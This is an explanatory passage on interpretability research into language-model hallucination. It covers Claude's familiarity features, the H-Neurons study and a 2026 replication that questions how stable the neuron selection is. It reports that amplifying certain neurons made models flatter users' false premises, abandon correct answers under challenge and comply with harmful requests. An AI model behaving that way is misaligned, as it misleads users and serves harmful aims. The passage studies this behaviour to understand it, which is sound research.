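A familiarity signal can also cause an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The features had apparently responded to Karpathy's familiar name, even though Claude couldn't reliably name one of his papers. A unit that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the answer will be correct.

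### Neurons linked to hallucination

Such a false but plausible answer is called a hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination in actual feedforward neurons. They asked models trivia questions, collected correct and false answers, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. The training penalized the total size of the classifier's weights, which set most of them to 0. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, meaning that larger contributions from them made the classifier more likely to predict a false answer.

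Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 was enough for fairly accurate predictions. The table shows three of the six models, with the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
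| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifier was trained only on trivia, so its success on biomedical questions suggests that the signal is fairly general. But for the smaller Llama model, it did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things. The accuracies are for the whole set of neurons, so they don't show how well any single neuron separates true answers from false ones.

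Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a number between 0 and 3. Raising the activations generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Lowering them generally had the opposite effect, although the trend was not always steady. The team concluded that the neurons reflect a tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

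Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical model from the same family. They could again predict false answers, very well for biomedical questions but only modestly for questions people had typed into a search engine. But silencing the neurons had little effect. In Gemma, silencing nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the H-neurons.

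Perhaps surprisingly, accuracy fell when the researchers silenced neurons linked to false answers. They scored refusals as incorrect, so the drop could partly reflect more refusals rather than more false answers. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the larger effects on compliance that Gao and colleagues found.

The more serious problem is that the method could easily have chosen different neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. A penalty on the sum of the weights is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so small chance variations in the data can determine which neuron is selected. A penalty on the squared weights favours an equal split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1².

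Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the method had left out. When they switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked among the top. Repeating the search on resampled data also changed part of the selection. Some neurons were more consistent, and one in layer 16 appeared across different datasets and in both models. For most of the others, selection shows that a neuron carries information about false answers, but an unselected neuron may carry nearly the same information.
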